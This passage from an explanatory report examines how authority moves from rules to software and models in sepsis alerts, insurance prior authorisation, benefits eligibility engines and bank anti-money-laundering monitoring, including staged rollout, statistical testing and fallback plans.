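The rate of false alerts depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of the patients the model flagged during their stay developed sepsis. But the model rescores each patient repeatedly, and when every prediction is counted separately, only about 4% of alerts were right, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. The second figure is closer to the real workload, because a nurse has to deal with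 each alert as it arrives.

Better ranking also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. The strongest evidence on deaths comes from a trial of a simple rule, qSOFA. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on qSOFA alerts in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts, after adjustment for other differences.

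The evidence for learned models is promising but less secure. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a model in use at five US hospitals. Among sepsis patients it had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow responses, so the quick group may have included people whose sepsis was easier to recognise. A hospital that already has a working rule should therefore ask for a trial comparing the two.

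### Alerts that doctors override

Rules that warn doctors about drug interactions flag too many prescriptions. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled published studies and found that doctors overrode about 90% of these alerts. The rules check whether two drugs can interact, but often don't account for a low dose or for blood tests the doctor has already arranged.

Many overrides are sensible. Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined several kinds of medication alerts for hospital patients and judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. But many were not, and a doctor who has dismissed many pointless warnings may not read the next one.

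A hospital could turn an important alert into a hard gate that blocks the order. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this on orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Doctors had to contact the pharmacy to get past the block. They dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in a control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Unlike a trading firm's order limit, this block had no safe default, because withholding a drug can also do harm.

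### When is decision-support software a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the agency set out its current reading of the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
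- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that issues time-critical directives or does not show its logic is also likely to be regulated, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought went beyond the statute. The FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review.

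None of the conditions depends on whether the software uses rules or AI. EndoGov would probably count as a device because it analyses tissue images, even though anyone can read its rules. A sepsis alarm that tells staff to act at once would probably count too, whether it ran on qSOFA or a learned model. A program that compares a prescription with a published list of drug interactions could be exempt.

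The fourth condition concerns what a clinician is able to review, but it can't ensure that a busy doctor does so. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) centres its account of the changes on this problem, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

### Software that may approve but not refuse

US health insurers often require approval before they pay for a treatment. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 800 that clearly meet the policy and sends the other 200 to clinicians, who can approve or refuse them. If the software makes a mistake, the insurer may pay for unnecessary care or a patient may have to wait, but only a clinician can refuse a request.

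California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, made part of this arrangement compulsory. An insurer's "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; only a physician or another qualified health professional may do so. The software must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. These limits apply to simple rule-based software as well as language models. They don't cover Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, or most employers that fund their own health plans, because federal law governs both.

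The ban on delay is hard to apply. If the 800 approved patients get an answer in seconds and the other 200 wait five days, the software has arguably delayed care for those 200 by not approving it. An insurer could reply that the wait comes from the review the law requires. A time limit on the review would protect patients better than arguing over what caused the delay.

Medicare is testing a similar arrangement in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician may decide not to approve a request. But the companies still gain from refusals, because Medicare pays them a share of the money they save it, adjusted for the quality of their work.

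### The lawsuit over nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, based on similar past patients. In November 2023, families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care too early, and that it pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide for planning care.

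The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The families base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But even at 10%, about 1,000 patients would have wrongly lost their care, and at most about 20 of them would have appealed.

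In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the families' contract claims go ahead and dismissed most of the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. He didn't decide whether the allegations were true. In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee had found from company records that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing fits the families' account but doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise.

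Medicare told private insurers in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. If an algorithm such as nH Predict forecasts 17 days of care for an 84-year-old with a broken hip and she still can't stand on day 17, the insurer has to assess her condition before ending coverage and can't rely only on the average recovery time of similar patients.

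### Does the reviewer still decide?

A clinician who signs every refusal formally satisfies SB 1120 but may have little influence on the outcome. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Cigna's software matched diagnoses against a list of accepted procedures, so even simple rules can reduce a reviewer's role to signing.

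More time may not be enough to keep reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

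*Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people relied on a language model in a similar way when answering questions outside medicine. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to a model that was itself right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it every time. This is weak evidence that an insurer could do without a human reviewer, because the questions had known answers and the model had no financial interest in them. A patient facing a refusal needs a reviewer who can notice what the software missed and who loses nothing by disagreeing with it.

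Hiding the software's recommendation from the reviewer isn't enough if the software approves all the easy cases, because the reviewer then knows that it wouldn't approve any of the cases they receive. The insurer can fix this by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved and asking the reviewer to record a decision before seeing any score.

The same procedure can measure who holds authority in practice. Suppose clinicians refuse 10% of a random set of requests when they can't see the software's recommendation, and 40% of a comparable set when they see that it recommends refusal. The recommendation accounts for about three-quarters of the refusals in the second set. The clinicians still have legal authority, but in practice the software's recommendations decide many of the refusals.

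### How a benefits engine works

Benefit entitlements are defining rules, so an engine can calculate them exactly. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income people in the US buy food. Suppose Rosa lives with her two children, earns $2,000 a month before tax and pays $1,500 for rent and utilities. In the year to September 2026, a family of three in most states qualified under the standard rules with earnings up to $2,888 a month, and its benefit followed this formula:

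```
adjusted income   = 80% of earnings − 209            = 1,391
housing deduction = the smaller of 744 and
                    housing costs − adjusted income / 2 = 744
net income        = 1,391 − 744                      = 647
monthly benefit   = 785 − 30% of net income          = 590
```

Rosa's housing deduction would be about $804 without the $744 cap. The cap doesn't apply to a household with a member who is disabled or at least 60, so if Rosa were disabled, she would get about $608. An engine has to encode many such links between rules, and states add their own options.

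A mistake in encoding a rule can affect a whole state. In 2023, federal officials found that many states' systems were handling automatic renewals of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, by household. The law requires a separate decision for each person, and children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. The systems could end a child's coverage because the family hadn't returned a form that only the parents needed to complete. As in Robodebt, the systems had applied the wrong rule consistently, and states had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people.

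Encoded rules can also help check an agency's decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that encodes California's SNAP rules and tests whether an agency's stated reason for a decision fits them. The notice sent to the applicant is often the only public evidence of how the agency applied the law. The system's cases come from appeals, so it can't show how often notices are wrong for people who don't appeal.

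### Turning benefit policy into code

State policy manuals can run to more than 1,000 pages, and agencies struggle to keep their software up to date with them. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, tested whether language models could help. The researchers used GPT-4o and two chatbots from the same period, so the results are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes to look for than for judging what current models can do.

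In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without any source documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right. When it was given passages from the state manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One of the remaining errors, the length of time for which Georgia approves a household, occurred because the researchers' collection of policy documents lacked that information and the model gave an answer anyway.

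Giving the model a manual didn't guarantee a sensible answer. When the researchers asked who qualifies for SNAP in Georgia, the model's list began with an age range of 53 to 59. It had apparently taken that range from a passage about work rules and presented it as a condition for everyone.

In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide who must register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. A short prompt produced code that ran but gave wrong results, and a detailed prompt produced code that was only partly correct. The researchers also had the model work in stages, summarising the policy, then outlining the logic and finally writing the code. This program didn't run, although they had expected this method to give the best results. The outline had exempted every carer, although the policy exempts only those looking after a young child or an incapacitated person, and such errors carried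 over into each later stage. A person who checks the summary before the model continues could catch them early. The researchers had no test cases written by experts, but they recommend using them.

### Answering questions about benefits

Many people ask chatbots about their benefits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests how well a model answers questions about SNAP that policy experts have reviewed. A second model simulates the person asking, and a third grades the answer against about seven criteria. The best score rose from 68.1% when the benchmark appeared in June to 76.93%, by Claude Opus 5, on 12 October 2026.

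The score is the share of criteria met, not the share of answers that were fully right. If a model had a 77% chance of meeting each of seven criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all seven in only about 16% of its answers. The criteria are probably related, so the real share may be higher. The marking is also imperfect. The marking model agreed with experts on 80.6% of a sample of criteria and was usually stricter when they disagreed.

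Some of the missing knowledge isn't public. In a sample conversation, a model had to explain when unspent SNAP benefits expire in Missouri. Federal rules let a state count 274 days either from the last time the household used its card or from the date of each payment. The model explained both options but couldn't find out which Missouri uses, because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It sensibly advised spending the money within 274 days of each payment. A state could fix this kind of problem by publishing its rules.

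Asking follow-up questions helped the models more than searching the web. The models' average score in the June tests was 28.2% with neither, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with follow-up questions and 58.4% with both. For example, a model can't determine whether the housing cap applies to Rosa without asking whether she is disabled.

This suggests using the model to interview applicants. It could collect facts about Rosa's household, pay and rent, show her what it has recorded, and pass the facts to an engine that calculates the $590. A caseworker would check the facts and handle anything the rules leave open. Caseworkers can also use such models to answer their own questions, but there is a similar risk that they will rely on them too much. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate.

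## How can authority be moved from rules to a model safely?

A bank can move authority in stages, starting with tests that affect no customers and ending with the removal of individual rules. Before each stage, it decides what evidence would justify going further and what would require going back. In a 2018 joint statement on money-laundering controls, US regulators asked bank managers to judge when a new approach is ready to replace or augment an existing one, according to Compliance Cohort's *FinCEN Issues Statement to Cultivate BSA/AML Innovation*.

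Suppose Amira's bank wants a model to close alerts and later to choose whom staff investigate. It will accept at most one wrongly closed alert in 1,000. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who has authority | Evidence needed to go further | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Rules and staff | Model finds more of the known suspicious customers for the same number of alerts | None, as nothing has changed yet |
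| Parallel run | Rules and staff | Staff investigate 3,000 alerts the model would have closed and find nothing suspicious | Live data are incomplete or differ from the test data |
| Limited authority | Model closes the lowest-scoring alerts, staff handle the rest | Six months of random checks within the limit | Three wrong closures in a month's sample of 500 |
| Wider authority | Model closes more alerts and raises its own | A fresh sample for each new group of cases | Same test, applied to each group |
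| Retiring rules | Model, except where the law fixes the answer | A year in which the alerts that only one rule raised led nowhere | A check finds a case the retired rule would have caught |

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the bank runs the model on old cases and compares the results with what investigators found. The model should receive only facts that the bank had at the time. If the files include later entries, such as a note that the bank closed the account, the model will appear better than it is.

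The bank should count missed cases as well as false positives. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared a machine-learning model with simple rules on about 1.43 million simulated transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were right, but it missed 96% of the laundering. The rules missed 69%, but only 525 of their roughly 150,000 alerts were right. The rules were crude, and the model would have caught more with a lower threshold. A fair replay sets the threshold so that both systems raise the same number of alerts, ideally a number that staff could investigate.

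### Comparing the systems where they disagree

Cases on which both systems give the same answer can't show which is better. McNemar's test, a statistical method from 1947, therefore uses only the disagreements. Suppose the bank has 200 past customers whom investigators found suspicious:

| | Model flagged | Model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules flagged | 120 | 15 |
| Rules missed | 35 | 30 |

The model found 155 of them and the rules 135. If the two were equally good, the 50 disagreements would tend to split evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how uneven the split is:

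```
χ² = (35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0
```

Equally good systems would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and 8.0 or more about 0.5% of the time, so the model's lead is probably real. If the two systems disagree on very few cases, the bank should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Five disagreements that all favoured the model would be inconclusive, because five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

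A value below 3.84 doesn't show that the systems are equally good. If the disagreements had split 25 to 25, the model's true detection rate could still be about seven percentage points below the rules'. This matters when a bank has to show that its model would detect risk at least as well as the system it replaces. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a report from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a global bank, apparently HSBC, that had to show this to several regulators. According to Katkov, HSBC itself was stricter and required the model to outperform the old system before going live in each country.

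The bank should also read the 15 cases that only the rules caught. If 12 of them involved split cash deposits, it should keep the rule that finds those, even though the model does better overall.

A disagreement between the model and the rules is useful evidence only if someone has established which was right. At another bank in the HKMA report, a model rated 42% of customers as high risk when the rules had rated them medium. The report presents this as better detection, but a model that overestimates risk could produce the same figure.

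### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Past data come from cases that the old system selected. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of this selection using small loans that the online lender Monedo made in Spain. Of 39,579 borrowers accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of 1,967 applicants whom Monedo approved at random. In a simulation, testing a model only on accepted borrowers gave an estimate that 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

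The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants a lender would normally refuse. This is expensive because the loans are high-risk. Suppose Nora's bank lends $2,000 each to 400 such applicants. If 15% default and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the defaults cost it $72,000, partly offset by interest from the other loans. In return, the bank learns the default rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. But people who repay $2,000 might not be able to repay $18,000. The bank can't include minors, and it should limit the experiment to applicants refused under proxy rules and exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the loan.

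Estimating the missing outcomes costs less than lending to a random sample of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues drew a random outcome for each refused applicant, with the odds set by the lender's existing score, then repeated this many times and averaged the results. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. In simulations, even poor guesses worked better than ignoring refused applicants. But the estimates rely on a score built without those applicants' outcomes, so a random sample is better evidence.

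In money-laundering detection, the missing cases are customers who never raised an alert, because nobody investigated them. Even for customers the bank reported, a government investigation can take months to conclude, according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022).

Banks look for missed cases with below-the-line testing, in which staff investigate customers just under an alert threshold. Suppose 5,000 customers at Amira's bank each made three cash deposits of $6,000 to $8,000 in a month, just too small to trigger its rule. Staff investigate a random 300, which takes 300 hours at an hour per customer, and find six suspicious, or 2%. The whole group probably contains around 100 suspicious customers, so the bank should consider lowering the threshold. In above-the-line testing, staff investigate customers just over the threshold. If staff find nothing suspicious, the bank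 can consider raising it.

HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists both tests among the methods banks commonly use. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) reports that US examiners also test below the threshold and that regulators have penalised institutions that let staff numbers determine the results.

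Testing near a threshold won't find a gang whose deposits are all far below it. A random sample of all unflagged customers might, but in the earlier example only one in 8,200 of them was a launderer, so the bank would need about 24,600 investigations for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The bank would do better to sample heavily among the unflagged customers with the highest model scores and lightly among the rest.

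### Running both systems at once

In a parallel run, both systems judge the same live cases, but only the old system's decisions take effect. This can reveal faults that a replay on prepared data would miss. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) found that a few banks had lost track of critical data while changing their core banking systems, which could leave long gaps in monitoring. A bank can look for such gaps by checking daily that the same transactions reach both systems.

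*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, published by an association of banks, calls the parallel run "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment". The group prefers to test new models on historical data, and it is right that a model shouldn't have to reproduce every poor alert from the system it replaces. The HKMA found that some banks still ran the old and new systems in parallel early in deployment. This is worthwhile if the bank uses the parallel run to check live data and investigate disagreements between the systems, rather than just count how many old alerts the model repeats.

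Before a bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs against losses, US regulations require a parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters, according to the eCFR, the online federal code. The bank can switch only after its supervisor finds that the run was satisfactory and that the bank can keep complying, according to a regulatory notice on vLex. A year covers only part of a four-year loan, so a lender may have to judge its model partly on early signs, such as missed payments.

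### How many clean cases are enough?

During the parallel run, staff at Amira's bank still investigate every alert from the rules, including those the model would have closed. Suppose they investigate *n* of those and find nothing suspicious. If the true share of wrong closures were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest plausible value of *p*:

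```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for judging operations with no recorded complications, provided there were more than 30 cases. To claim with 95% confidence that the model wrongly closes fewer than one alert in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 cases with no wrong closures. A stricter method from the University of York allows a 2.5% chance of making this claim wrongly, instead of 5%, which raises the number to about 3,700. If the model wrongly closes one alert, the bank needs about 4,700 cases in total at the 5% level, or about 6,300 if it wrongly closes two.

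The bank must choose the sample size in advance. If it restarts the count after every wrong closure, even a poor model will eventually produce 3,000 clean cases in a row. A good model can also fail, since one that wrongly closes one alert in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a mistake.

The cases also have to be independent, so 3,000 alerts from 200 customers are much weaker evidence than 3,000 from different customers. And they have to match the claim. Clean closures don't show that the model finds 99.9% of launderers. Showing that would take about 3,000 known launderers. If the bank knows of only 60 and the model finds them all, it might still miss 5% of all launderers.

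In the earlier example, the model would have closed 9,080 alerts, including 80 about launderers. A random sample of 3,000 of those closures would include about 26 alerts about launderers, so the model would clearly fail. The bank could still test whether the model can safely close a smaller group of alerts with the lowest scores.

### Limited authority first

The HKMA describes a bank that introduced a model to score every alert. Staff reviewed the high-risk alerts, and the system closed the low-risk ones automatically. Staff also checked a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracked the share that the system had closed wrongly.

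Amira's bank could check 500 random closures a month and return the work to staff if three or more were wrong. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, the check would return the work by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the rate rises to one in 100, the check has about an 88% chance of catching the change in the first month. The bank should leave accounts where a single mistake would do great harm, such as a government minister's, out of the early groups whatever their scores.

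Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without such checks. In 2013, it introduced MiDAS, rule-based software that decided many fraud cases with no staff involvement. It stopped these automatic decisions in 2015. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of them, it found that 93% were wrong. At that error rate, the chance of checking five random cases and finding no mistakes would have been about one in 600,000.

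Each expansion of the model's authority needs new evidence, because a clean record on low-scoring alerts doesn't show how the model handles higher-scoring ones. The Federal Reserve similarly advises banks to consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original use.

International bank capital standards go further by making permission depend on continued results. Under the BIS's *Internal models approach*, each trading desk must pass tests before the bank can use its own model for that desk, and the bank must repeat the tests every quarter. One test counts the days on which a desk's losses exceed a level that the model predicts they will exceed on one day in 100. That should happen two or three times in 250 trading days, and a desk with more than 12 such days in a year fails. The bank must then use a standard formula for that desk. Every bank has to be able to calculate this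 formula, according to *How does the FRTB internal models approach work* from the training site AcadiFi, so the fallback is ready before a desk fails.

### Retiring rules and keeping a way back

A bank should retire rules one at a time, so that it can trace any later rise in missed cases to a particular change. Suppose one rule raised 500 alerts last year that the model would not have raised, and none proved suspicious. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of suspicious alerts is 3/500, or 0.6%, so retiring the rule could still lead to about three missed cases a year. A year with no suspicious alerts always gives a limit of about three cases, however many alerts the rule raised, because 3/*n* of *n* alerts is three. Three missed cases might be acceptable for small cash deposits but not for terrorist financing.

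This evidence applies only to the model version the bank tested. The bank should therefore fix the version and thresholds, and rerun its stored cases before accepting an update. It should also rerun them at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), calls for end-to-end testing before and after implementation, and for a compliance officer or senior manager to approve changes. US banks must notify the Federal Reserve of changes to their capital models that would materially alter the results, under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Ongoing qualification*. Hong Kong banks generally review their monitoring every 12 to 24 months, and some also review it after a surge in alerts, a new product or a new laundering method, according to the HKMA.

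The old rules can stop working while they are switched off, for example because another team renames a data field. The bank should run them on a sample of current cases every month and practise switching back to them. It also needs enough trained staff to investigate the cases the rules flag. In the earlier example, the rules produced 10,000 investigations and the model 4,000. If the bank cuts its team to match the lower number, a return to the rules will leave 6,000 cases uninvestigated. It could rank its rules by how many useful alerts they produced, so that it can restart the best ones first.

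Rules that define the correct answer should stay, because a model can at best match them. The Wolfsberg Group supports new methods but recommends combining models with rules, and it considers rules effective for well-defined risks such as certain reporting requirements. Amira's bank must still report cash transactions above $10,000, and Nora's bank must still decline applicants under 18.
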